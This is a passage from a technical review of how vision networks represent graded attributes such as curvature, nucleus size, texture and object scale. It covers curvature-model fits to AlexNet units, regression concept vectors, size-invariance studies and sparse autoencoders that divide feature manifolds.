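Rᵢ = k · maxⱼ [ exp(−(cᵢⱼ − μc)² / 2σc²) · exp(−(aᵢⱼ − μa)² / 2σa²) ]

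The two factors are tuning curves for curvature and angular position, with peaks at μc and μa and widths σc and σa, and k sets the scale. The response depends only on the point that matches best. To fit a unit, Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values of each of the four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with the unit's activations.

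The table shows some of the best-fitting units. FC7 is one of AlexNet's last three layers, which are fully connected, so every unit in them receives input from the whole image. The last column describes the photographs that activate each unit most strongly.

| Unit | Correlation with model | Curvature: peak (width) | Angular position: peak (width) | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2-113 | 0.76 | 0.9 (0.39) | 134° (22°) | Lines at one orientation |
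| Conv3-334 | 0.73 | 0.2 (0.12) | 157° (171°) | Circular objects |
| Conv4-203 | 0.71 | 0.2 (0.16) | 292° (171°) | Vehicle wheels |
| Conv5-144 | 0.65 | 0.9 (0.29) | 89° (30°) | Wolf ears, steeples |
| FC7-3591 | 0.78 | −0.1 (0.16) | 112° (44°) | Starfish, upright ears |

With the parameters for Conv2-113, a bend in the ideal position with a curvature of 0.5 gives 59% of the maximum response, and a bend with the ideal curvature of 0.9 but 22° out of position gives 61%. The model includes the degree of curvature, but a single activation isn't enough to distinguish a difference in curvature from a difference in position.

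Conv3-334 and Conv4-203 have roughly the opposite tuning to InceptionV1's curve detectors. They are narrowly tuned to curvature, and their angular width of 171° is the largest that the fit allowed, so their responses hardly depend on angular position. However, Pospisil and colleagues interpret both as circle detectors. A circle has the same curvature throughout, so in this model a unit that detects circles of one size would look the same as a unit that detects one degree of curvature.

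The two networks' results also can't be put on one scale. The Circuits researchers measured radius in pixels, while Pospisil and colleagues used a normalised curvature on shapes up to 32 pixels across.

### How many units resemble V4 cells

From the second layer onwards, the fits improved modestly with depth, and the median correlation in each layer was somewhat higher than the median of 0.48 for 109 V4 cells. But noise in the recordings lowers the correlations for cells, and after a correction for this noise, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer.

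Training greatly improved the model's fit. In an untrained AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the top of the trained network's range. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07, so the model doesn't fit just any set of responses.

A V4 cell also keeps much the same order of preference among shapes when they move within its receptive field. Pospisil and colleagues measured this translation invariance as

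TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) · SD(pⱼ)

where pᵢ is the list of a unit's responses to all the shapes at position i, and the sums run over all pairs of positions. TI is 1 if the responses keep the same pattern everywhere and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Conv2-113 scores only 0.70. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but which shapes it responded to had almost nothing to do with its choices at the centre. A curvature tuning curve measured at one position would not have predicted the other.

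Only the last four layers, from Conv5 onwards, had median TI values close to or above that of the V4 cells. The reviewers at the journal *eLife* thought the result unsurprising because convolutional networks are designed to tolerate shifts. Pospisil and colleagues replied that the untrained network has the same design but much lower invariance.

The study set no cut-off for resembling V4, so it gives no single percentage of units that do. In a random sample of 100 units from FC7, many scored higher than the average V4 cell on both measures, but only a few came near the best V4 values, a correlation of 0.80 and a TI of 0.97. Most of the 100 units from the second layer were far from those values. The closest unit in the whole network was FC7-3591, with a correlation of 0.77 and a TI of 0.91.

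They also searched for the AlexNet unit that best predicted each V4 cell's responses to shapes left out of the fit. That unit did better than the curvature model for 53 of the 109 cells and worse for the other 56, but most of the differences were not significant.

### Objections to drawn stimuli and hand labels

White shapes on black are unlike anything in ImageNet, so a unit's response to them may reveal little about its response to photographs. Pospisil and colleagues checked whether the shapes activated the network at all. In the convolutional layers, the shapes produced a range of activations similar to or larger than the range for photographs, but in the fully connected layers their range was a third to a half of that for photographs. For the ten most V4-like units in each layer, the best photograph produced about twice the activation of the best shape in Conv2 to Conv4, and more than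 eight times as much in the final layer.

They conclude that shape is only one of the things that activate the deepest units. In their reply to the reviewers, they add that the shapes can be informative even for these units. The output unit for "red wolf", for example, responds best to shapes with upward points that resemble ears.

The fit can be misleading, though. Conv2-113's fit suggests a preference for sharp convex bends, but in photographs the unit responds most to lines at one orientation, whether or not they belong to an object's boundary. The shapes that activated it had long edges running to a point at the upper left, and it was probably responding to those edges. Similarly, unit 4a:406 looked to the Circuits researchers like a detector for upward curves with some puzzling responses at other angles, until photographs suggested that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at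 an angle.

Evidence from the brain is more reassuring about curvature itself. *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* describes V4 cells that were selective for curved contours in natural images. Cells in V1, an earlier visual area, preferred straight contours in the same images, so the images themselves don't explain the V4 result. But *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* reports that V4 cells are also selective for textures, repeating patterns and eye-like motifs, which a set of plain white shapes can't test.

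Another objection is that the measurements are fragile. The heatmaps for 3b:379 contain thin wisps where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature shifts the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers accept that this makes the curve detectors "fragile and non-robust" and say the problem is general, appearing as early as the network's second layer. The broad shape of the heatmap still holds, but when a tuning curve has only a few points, one of them could easily fall on a wisp. Averaging over several slightly different drawings at each point would make the curve more reliable.

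The hand labels also have problems. Cammarata found subtle curves hard to judge after looking at hundreds of images, because he began to see afterimages. Many images he hadn't labelled as curves also activated the unit. The researchers examined these using attribution, which shows which parts of an image contribute to a unit's activation, and found faint curves in many of them. They suggest that 3b:379 is better than a person at spotting curves. That may be right, but attribution highlights whatever activates the unit, and someone who expects a curve may be too quick to see one. Drawn curves avoid this problem because the experimenter knows where each curve is and how sharply it bends.

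## Texture density and size: fitting a direction to a measured quantity

An experimenter can draw an arc of any radius, but size and texture are often easier to measure in existing images. An outline gives an object's area in pixels, and a formula gives the contrast of a texture. The experimenter can then fit a weighted combination of units that predicts the measurement. Net2Vec does something similar, but its target is a yes/no label instead of a number.

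*Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) introduced the method as an extension of TCAV. A regression concept vector is the direction in a layer's activations along which the measured quantity rises fastest.

### From measurements to a direction

Let cⱼ be the value measured in image j, and let Φ(xⱼ) be the layer's activations for that image, written as one list. Least-squares regression finds the weights v that minimise the total squared error in

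cⱼ ≈ v · Φ(xⱼ)

usually with a constant added. In this invented example, a layer has two units, and somebody has measured the average area of the cell nuclei in four patches of tissue.

| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Measured area | Predicted area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 37 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 68 | 61 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 26 | 19 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 36 | 43 |

The best prediction is 37 plus 12 times the first unit's activation minus 9 times the second's. Scaling the weights (12, −9) to length 1 gives the regression concept vector (0.8, −0.6).

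R² measures the quality of the fit. It is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average, which here is 1 − 196/1,096, or 0.82. Perfect predictions give 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. R² can be negative on images not used in the fit. Computing it for each layer shows which layer has the linear combination of activations that best predicts the attribute.

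A good fit doesn't mean that the network uses the attribute. To test for that, Graziani and colleagues calculate how the network's output f changes as the activations move along v:

S = (∂f/∂Φ) · v

Suppose f is the probability of a tumour, and its gradients for three new patches are (0.5, 0), (0.3, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.2). The sensitivities S are then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so moving towards larger nuclei raises the tumour probability in all three.

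TCAV summarises the sensitivities by the share that are positive, which is 1 here. Graziani and colleagues propose a bidirectional relevance score instead:

Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S)

In the example, the raw score for nucleus area is 0.82 × 0.3/0.1 = 2.46. They then divide every concept's raw score by the largest absolute score in the set. If another concept had a raw score of −4.92, its final score would be −1 and nucleus area's would be 0.5. A final score of −1 means only that no other concept in the set had a higher absolute score, and adding a new concept can change all the scores.

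They introduced Br partly because TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivities, but Br ignores their overall size too. If the three sensitivities were 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002, the mean and the standard deviation would both be a hundred times smaller, and Br would still be 2.46. It measures how consistent an influence is relative to its average, so a tiny influence can get a high score.

### Nuclei in breast tissue

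Pathologists grade breast cancer partly by the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei. Graziani and colleagues took a ResNet101 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on more than 40,000 tissue patches to separate tumour from healthy tissue, which it did with 92.4% accuracy. For the regression they used 300 breast-tissue patches from a different dataset, in which annotators had outlined the nuclei. They averaged six measurements over the nuclei in each patch:

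- area, in pixels
- eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long, thin ellipse
- Euler number, the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes
- contrast, which is high if neighbouring pixels differ a lot in brightness
- correlation, which is high if a pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's
- angular second moment (ASM), which is high if the same few pairs of brightness values keep recurring

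The last three are Haralick measures, a standard set of texture statistics. In the 2018 study, the regression fit area and all three texture measures in early layers, but it didn't reliably fit eccentricity or Euler number. For Euler number, R² averaged almost zero and varied widely between runs, probably because a solid nucleus always has an Euler number of 1, which leaves little variation to predict.

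The failure with eccentricity matters more because eccentricity is the closest of the six to roundness. But it doesn't show that the network doesn't encode roundness. The network could encode it nonlinearly, or 300 patches could be too few to find it.

Graziani and colleagues computed each score 30 times and used a t-test to compare the results with the values expected from a random direction, 0.5 for TCAV and 0 for Br. *Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020) reported new scores for the same task, covering the four measures with usable fits. The table combines the 2018 p-values with the 2020 scores.

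| Measure | p-value, TCAV | p-value, Br | TCAV | Br |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −1 |
| ASM | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Contrast | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Area | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Eccentricity | 0.02 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Euler number | 0.01 | 1.0 | – | – |

Higher contrast inside the nuclei makes the network more likely to predict "tumour". Graziani and colleagues note that this agrees with the grading guidelines, which treat unusually dark nuclei as a warning sign. The results for Euler number show an advantage of Br. TCAV's p-value is right at the study's significance level of 0.01, although the direction is probably meaningless, while Br multiplies the score by an R² near zero.

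For area, a TCAV of 0.34 means that larger nuclei lowered the tumour probability in about two thirds of the images, but a positive Br means that they raised it on average. These can both be true, since sensitivities of −0.1, −0.1 and 0.5, for example, have a positive mean although two of the three are negative. The p-values of 0.001 don't show which description is better, so the individual sensitivities are worth plotting before anyone concludes that the network associates large nuclei with cancer.

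### Many activations and few patches

The 2018 study flattened each layer, treating every position of every activation map as a separate variable. One of the later layers of a ResNet101 has 1,024 units with 14 × 14 maps, or 200,704 activations per patch. With only 300 patches, least squares can fit any set of measurements perfectly, even random numbers. An R² computed on the same patches would be uninformative, because it would be 1 for all six measures.

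The 2018 paper says R² was computed for all the patches and mentions no separate test set. However, R² was near zero for Euler number, which could not have happened if the regression had fit its training patches perfectly and been scored on those same patches. The 2020 paper describes R² as a measure of performance on unseen data.

Flattening still leaves far more weights to learn than there are patches. In 2020, Graziani and colleagues therefore also tried pooling, which reduces each unit's activation map to one number, either its maximum or its average. The table shows R² for nucleus area, from the first layer tested to the last.

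| | conv1 | res2a | res2b | res2c | res3a | res4a | res5a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 64 | 256 | 256 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| No pooling | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Maximum | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The finding that the network represents area early depends on how the experimenter summarises the activations. Without pooling, the first layer does about two thirds as well as the best layer, but with pooling, the last layers are clearly better.

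The low scores in the res2 layers may come from the regression rather than the network. Least squares is least stable when there are about as many weights as examples, because it can then fit nearly every training point, but only with extreme weights. These layers have 256 units, and there were 300 patches. This wouldn't explain the zero for average pooling at conv1, which has only 64 units.

Graziani and colleagues also report an adjusted R², which subtracts the improvement that extra variables produce by chance. For maximum pooling at conv1, the adjustment lowers the R² for area from 0.34 to 0.16 and for contrast from 0.24 to 0.04. Fitting 64 random variables to the same 300 patches would give an R² of about 0.21 on those patches, so by this standard the result for contrast is barely better than chance.

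But the adjustment is meant for scores on the training patches, and these scores probably come from unseen ones. A regression with 256 variables would score above 0.8 on the 300 patches it was fitted to, even if the variables were random, yet the table contains zeros. If so, the 0.24 doesn't need the adjustment.

A more direct check is to shuffle the measurements among the images, repeat the fit, and score both the original and shuffled fits on unseen images. Patches from the same slide resemble each other, so each slide's patches should all go into either the training set or the test set.

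Ridge regression also helps by adding a penalty, λ‖v‖², that discourages extreme weights. Combined with pooling, it gave an R² for ASM of 0.64 at res3a and 0.71 at res5a, compared with 0.52 and 0.70 for maximum pooling alone. The gain is larger in the earlier layer, where the number of units is closer to the number of patches.

### When the direction follows something else

Even a direction that fits well can capture an attribute that is only correlated with the one of interest. In the 2020 paper, Graziani and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then fitted directions for eccentricity and perimeter. Both fits had an R² of 0.91, but the directions were 174° apart, or nearly opposite. Ones are elongated with short perimeters, while zeros are rounder with longer perimeters. Both directions may therefore mainly separate zeros from ones rather than isolate an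 attribute of shape.

Eccentricity still reached an R² of 0.86 with all ten digits, so a network can represent it roughly linearly, even though the regression on nuclei showed no reliable sign of this.

They also studied curvature, using InceptionV1, the architecture with the curve detectors described earlier, after training it to grade an eye disease in premature babies from outlines of retinal blood vessels. With average pooling, median vessel curvature had an R² of 0.73 in mixed3b, the layer where the Circuits researchers found their curve detectors. This fits the suggestion that the units in this layer together encode the degree of curvature, although training on retinas may have changed them.

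The evidence isn't conclusive. The images came from healthy and severely affected eyes, and doctors use vessel curvature to tell the two apart, so the direction may partly separate healthy eyes from diseased ones. Curvature also had an R² of 0.62 in the first layer, whose filters cover only a few pixels. That suggests some of the fit comes from features that accompany curvature, such as wider vessels.

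The sensitivity score has a separate problem, which units A and B from the first table of invented responses illustrate. Suppose B responds only to the contrast of an edge, and A responds to contrast plus curvature. The best direction for predicting curvature is A minus B, so moving along it raises A and lowers B. But increasing the curvature of an actual edge would change only A. If the network's output depended on B alone, the sensitivity along A minus B would be nonzero, even though changing the curvature would not affect the output.

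The direction that best predicts an attribute can differ from the direction in which the activations move when the attribute changes. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn the two directions as a pair. If the attribute can be changed in the images themselves, measuring the resulting change in the output avoids the problem.

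### "Dotted" doesn't specify a density

Broden's label "dotted", like "chequered", doesn't record density, so it applies to a photograph with ten dots and to one with five hundred. Regression could use the number of dots per unit area instead, but the studies of nuclei didn't measure anything equivalent.

If Haralick contrast is used in place of density, the fitted direction could follow the brightness of the dots in a texture more than their number. For a row of pixels, Haralick contrast is the average squared difference between neighbours. Suppose a row of ten pixels has two separate dots of brightness 1 on a background of 0. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs differ, so the contrast is 4/9, or 0.44. Adding a third dot raises it to 0.67, but doubling the brightness of the original two instead raises it to 1.78.

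The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 respond to something closer to density, a difference in spatial frequency between two sides of a region. Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. A photograph of a sharply focused hummingbird against a blurred background contains such a difference. The researchers tested the detectors with drawn waves, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, they mainly help later units find object boundaries, and those units often ignore which side has the finer pattern.

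The earlier units that feed these detectors, which form a fine-pattern group and a coarse-pattern group, are more useful for measuring a texture. The researchers analysed the network's weights to find how to combine the units in each group, without using regression. Similar detectors, built from similar components, appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, about 30% of the way through the layers, as in InceptionV1.

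Frequency and density are still different quantities. If the dots form a regular grid, halving the spacing doubles the frequency but quadruples the density. Irregularly scattered dots have no single frequency. A few tiny dots contain fine detail at a low density, so a unit that responds to fine detail could respond both to them and to a dense pattern.

Other work on textures mostly compares kinds of texture. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) used 225 images from 15 texture families and found that the second layer of a network grouped images from the same family more tightly than the first. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) concerns how such representations relate to human perception. The study of number sense mentioned earlier tested AlexNet with different numbers of objects, but number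 and density increase together only if the area stays the same.

None of these studies varies the density of a texture while holding the size and brightness of its elements constant, so they don't show whether any unit or direction tracks density. This would be fairly simple to test with drawn dots, whose number and size can be varied separately. A hundred dots of 4 pixels each and 25 dots of 16 pixels each both cover 400 pixels. On images of the same size, a unit that responds to the total dotted area would respond equally to both patterns, while a unit whose response is proportional to density would respond four times as strongly to the first.

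### Finding a leg at any size

The evidence for size is more direct. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) tested whether AlexNet, VGG16 and Mask R-CNN (which detects and outlines objects) represent a body part differently when the person looks larger or smaller. The concepts were leg, arm, foot, hand and eye.

Schwalbe learned a concept vector for each part with a modified form of Net2Vec. With the original settings, the set IoU for body parts was below 0.05, a score a program could get by marking every pixel. Removing the activation threshold made no noticeable difference, but a new error measure and different training settings improved the results considerably.

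The photographs came from MS COCO, which gives the positions of people's joints but not their height in pixels. Schwalbe estimated height from the distances between joints, assuming standard body proportions. A limb that points towards the camera looks too short, so if several estimates were available, Schwalbe used the largest. This worked for about 46% of the annotated people. The main experiments used three groups with these estimated heights relative to the image:

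- far: 0.20 to 0.38
- middle: 0.38 to 0.71
- close: 0.71 to 1.33 (above 1, the person doesn't fit in the picture)

Training a vector only on distant legs sometimes gave worse results than training it on all legs. If the network represented near and distant legs differently, the restricted training should have made the vector better at finding distant legs. In the best layers, the vectors for single size groups had cosine similarities above 0.7 with the vector for all sizes, and the "far" vectors differed most. Schwalbe concludes that the representations are mostly size-invariant and that the networks share at least part of them across sizes.

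However, a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so the "far" and "close" vectors could both be at that angle to the overall vector and still be at right angles to each other. A cosine of 0.7 is still well above chance, because unrelated directions in a layer with hundreds of units usually have a cosine near 0. Refitting the vector for one size group on several different sets of photographs would show how much of the difference comes from unstable training.

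Schwalbe also tried to rebuild the overall vector by combining the vectors for the separate groups. The closest combinations had a cosine similarity of at most 0.95 with the original, which suggests that training on one size at a time loses some information.

Schwalbe acknowledges that set IoU, the measure used to compare segmentation quality, penalises errors on small objects more heavily and is lower when the activation maps are coarse. If a predicted mask is one pixel too far to the right, a 20 × 20 square still has an IoU of 0.90, but a 4 × 4 square has only 0.60. Schwalbe found no differences between the size groups beyond those expected from this effect. Those differences could still mask a moderate bias against distant people, which would matter for a system that has to detect pedestrians.

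Size invariance here means that the same vector detects a leg at any size. The layer can still contain information about size. For example, one unit might output 5 wherever there is a leg, while another unit's output rises with the person's height. A vector trained to detect legs could use the first unit alone, so it would be the same for every size group. A regression on height would use the second unit.

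### Predicting how much of the image an object fills

Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021), in *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, ran the regression that Schwalbe's experiment leaves out. They used photographs that each contained a single albatross, kite or racing car, with a box drawn around it. They measured size as the fraction of the image's area that the box covered, which ranged from less than 1% to almost 100%. They averaged each unit's activation map, fitted the regression on 70% of the photographs and tested it on the rest.

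The table shows R² for the 441 albatross photographs at selected layers of InceptionV3, averaged over 25 runs. The last row is a control in which the sizes were shuffled among the photographs before the fit.

| | mixed0 | mixed2 | mixed3 | mixed6 | mixed8 | mixed10 | Before softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 256 | 288 | 768 | 768 | 1,280 | 2,048 | 1,000 |
| Trained network | −0.72 | −3.12 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.54 | −0.12 |
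| Random weights | −283 | −14.4 | −0.47 | −0.54 | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| Shuffled sizes | −5.75 | −20.6 | −1.81 | −1.62 | −0.98 | −1.24 | −3.90 |

A linear combination of units in the middle and later layers predicts an albatross's size well. Units in the untrained network don't allow this, so the size information depends on training. Results for the other two classes and for ResNet50 were similar.

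Graziani and colleagues attribute the failure in the early layers to receptive fields that are too small to cover the object. That is reasonable, but the regression may also contribute. The training set had about 309 photographs, and these layers have 256 to 288 units, so the number of weights is again close to the number of examples. The shuffled control is also at its worst in the early layers. Ridge regression would be a fairer test of whether these layers contain information about size.

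The drop at the end is easier to interpret. The final layer produces one score per class, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A classifier should give near and distant albatrosses the same label, so it makes sense for this layer to discard size. However, the result covers only linear predictions, as Graziani and colleagues acknowledge.

The loss of size information affects how well networks predict the area of cell nuclei. When the researchers removed the layers after the one with the best fit and trained the shortened networks on this task, the mean error fell from 81.9 to 54.9 pixels for InceptionV3 and from 70.1 to 54.8 for ResNet50. The regression method is available as a Python package called rcvtool, according to MedGIFT's *Paper on scale invariance in deep learning accepted in MAKE journal*.

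These results could arise even if no unit is tuned to size. Suppose a unit outputs 5 wherever it detects an albatross and 0 elsewhere, on a map with 100 positions. A bird that covers 4 positions gives an average of 0.2, and one that covers 40 gives 2, so after averaging, the albatross detector behaves as a ramp unit for size. A size-invariant detector like those in Schwalbe's study could therefore produce a high R² in this study. An experimenter could test whether the activations at a single position encode the object's size only by running the regression on individual positions inside the object.

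Enlarging the whole image is also an unreliable way to vary size. Graziani and colleagues fitted a direction to the widths of five images of pure noise, with no objects in them, and it predicted the widths of 20 others almost perfectly. Convolutional layers usually add a border of zeros around their input, which affects a larger share of the positions in a small feature map than in a large one. The prediction failed when the researchers averaged only the positions unaffected by the border. They therefore kept all the photographs at 299 × 299 pixels in the main experiment.

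The final predictions aren't perfectly invariant to size. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that rescaling an image slightly can drastically change a network's prediction. Graziani and colleagues found that the average probability of the correct class was roughly constant for image widths between 175 and 300 pixels, but the average can stay constant even when the probabilities for individual images change a lot.

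### Extracting concepts without resizing them

Some methods look for concepts without labels by grouping image pieces that produce similar activations. ACE (automatic concept-based explanations), a widely used one, cuts images along colour boundaries and enlarges each piece to the size of a full image. The enlargement is a problem when size matters. On a factory line with a fixed camera, a small hole in a metal part may be normal and a larger one a defect, but the two can look the same once enlarged.

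*Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) avoids enlarging image pieces. It cuts each image into a grid of squares, keeps the 10% that matter most to the prediction, and fills a full-sized image with copies of each one. It then groups these tiled images by their activations and scores each group with TCAV. If a 210-pixel image is divided into a 6 × 6 grid, each square is 35 pixels wide. A crack 5 pixels wide stays 5 pixels wide in the tiled image, but enlarging the square to full size would make it 30 pixels wide.

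In a network trained to find cracks in concrete, two example runs of SPACE each produced a single concept, which showed cracks and had the maximum score of 1. In the ACE runs, 80% of the concepts showed normal concrete, and the highest score was 0.61. On photographs of metal nuts, SPACE found one relevant concept at some settings, while the best version of ACE found about ten concepts, half of them relevant.

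Posada-Moreno and colleagues judged relevance by eye, which matters less here because cracks are easy to recognise. The larger problem is that SPACE also selects and groups the pieces differently from ACE, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from preserving scale.

SPACE also doesn't measure size. It outputs groups of example images, and someone still has to measure the holes in them to find out whether a group contains only large ones. Tiling changes some properties of a texture. On a 6 × 6 grid, a single hole becomes 36 holes of the same size, which changes the number of holes in the image and their overall density.

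## When a graded attribute is divided among many features

A regression concept vector works well when an attribute's value rises along one direction in a layer's activations. But a network can also divide an attribute such as curvature among several units, so that one responds to gentle bends, another to moderate ones and a third to sharp ones. Each unit looks easy to interpret when tested alone, because it responds to a narrow range of curvatures and little else. But no single unit represents curvature, because each indicates only how close the curvature is to the value it responds to most strongly.

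The curve detectors in InceptionV1 divide the range of curve orientations among them. Researchers disagree about whether such features are separate in the network or the methods for finding features split a continuous variable into pieces.

### Reading an orientation from eight features

Suppose eight features have preferred orientations 45° apart. They could be units, or features that a separate model extracted from the layer. Each feature's response is 9 at its preferred orientation and falls by 1 for every 5° away from it until it reaches 0.

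| Orientation of the curve | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20° | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40° | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 340° | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The 0° feature responds equally to curves at 20° and 340°, so its activation alone can't distinguish them, but the activations of the neighbouring features at 45° and 315° can. For the curve at 20°, the average of the two preferred orientations, weighted by the responses, is (5 × 0 + 4 × 45)/9 = 20°. For the curve at 340°, the 0° feature counts as 360°, and the average is (4 × 315 + 5 × 360)/9 = 340°.

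If the 20° curve is faint and both responses halve, the average is still 20°. But the 0° feature's response of 2.5, taken alone, could equally come from a strong curve at 32.5°.

Recovering an angle takes two weighted sums of the features, not one as in Net2Vec, because a position on a circle needs two coordinates. For the 20° curve, weighting each feature's response by the cosine of its preferred orientation gives a sum of 7.8, and weighting by the sine gives 2.8. The point (7.8, 2.8) lies at 19.9° from the horizontal axis.

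The eight responses also define a point in eight-dimensional space. As the curve turns through 360°, the point moves around a closed loop, and its position on the loop gives the orientation. Researchers call such a shape a manifold, meaning a line, loop or curved surface that has few dimensions of its own but lies in an activation space with many more.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

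A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features. Let x be the list of all the units' activations at one position in an image. The first part of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes an activation fᵢ(x) for each feature by taking a weighted sum of x, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero. The second part, the decoder, then rebuilds x:

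x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction in the layer's activations, b is a constant, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

(squared error of the rebuilt x) + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)

The second term is a sparsity penalty, which discourages having many active features. The dictionary usually contains several times as many features as the layer has units, but only a few are active at once. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Training uses no labels, so a person has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

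### New curve features in InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of the network, ending with mixed3b. For mixed3b, Gorton used only the branch with 5 × 5 filters, where the known curve detectors are concentrated, and a dictionary with eight times as many features as units. Gorton trained on 5 billion activations from ImageNet photographs, sampling positions with large activations more often because most positions produce small ones.

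The ten curve units from the original study, *Curve Detectors*, leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton tested the learned features with the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known units, and others responded to orientations in several of the gaps. Gorton plotted a subset of the new features and gave no total.

The autoencoders also split units that respond to more than one thing. One unit in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the autoencoder separated it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. A unit in an earlier layer, which the Circuits researchers could not categorise, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and striped patterns.

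The most striking case is a "double curve" unit, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. It split mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. The double-curve feature's maximum activation fell, and those of the single-curve features rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that how cleanly a unit splits depends on the sparsity penalty, which the experimenter chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents the results as examples, not a systematic survey.

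### Why an autoencoder might divide a circle

In the example above, a curve at 22.5° produces a response of 4.5 in both the 0° and the 45° feature. Suppose these features are units, and an autoencoder's dictionary has one direction for each. The activations for this curve then add up to 9. If the dictionary gains a direction halfway between the two, a single feature can reconstruct the same response with an activation of √(4.5² + 4.5²), or 6.4. The reconstruction error is still zero, and the sparsity penalty is 29% lower.

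Training could therefore produce a feature for 22.5° even though no unit prefers that orientation. Such a feature isn't enough to show that the network has a separate detector for that angle.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this effect with points on a plain circle. They trained autoencoders with different numbers of features, including 4, 8 and 24. The features divided the circle into arcs, and more features meant shorter arcs and a slightly lower loss. The loss kept falling until dozens of features covered the circle.

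Their main concern is that a common manifold could use up features that might otherwise represent rarer things. In their model, the i-th most common feature in the data occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and dividing a manifold among n learned features leaves a loss proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of different things that an autoencoder with N features discovers grows only as

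N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary a thousand times as large would discover only about 126 times as many things. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million features discovered just 3 million things.

But Michaud and colleagues also found strong evidence against this outcome. Every point on the plain circle is the same distance from the centre, as if all curves were equally strong. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension, which would be four for a circle. Those features probably pointed in the positive and negative directions along each axis.

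A likely reason is that a feature becomes active when the activations extend far enough in its direction. A threshold of 0.9 selects points within 26° of that direction at a distance of 1, but within 63° at a distance of 2, so the feature covers a wider arc at larger distances.

Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real networks. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often features fire in autoencoders for a language model. However, the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative under their formula, so this estimate is doubtful. They also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on mixed3b, and a meaningful fraction of its features had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Such neighbours could come from dividing a manifold finely or from learning the same feature twice.

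### Years, days and temperatures in a language model

The most detailed evidence of division comes from text. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of features is active everywhere on the manifold, and their varying activations give the position.
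- Shattering: each feature covers its own stretch, with almost no overlap.
- Dilution: many features cover overlapping stretches, and no small group is enough to rebuild the manifold.

Autoencoders were first tested on synthetic data made by adding together points from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. Capture was best when about four features could be active at once, while fewer led to shattering and more led to dilution.

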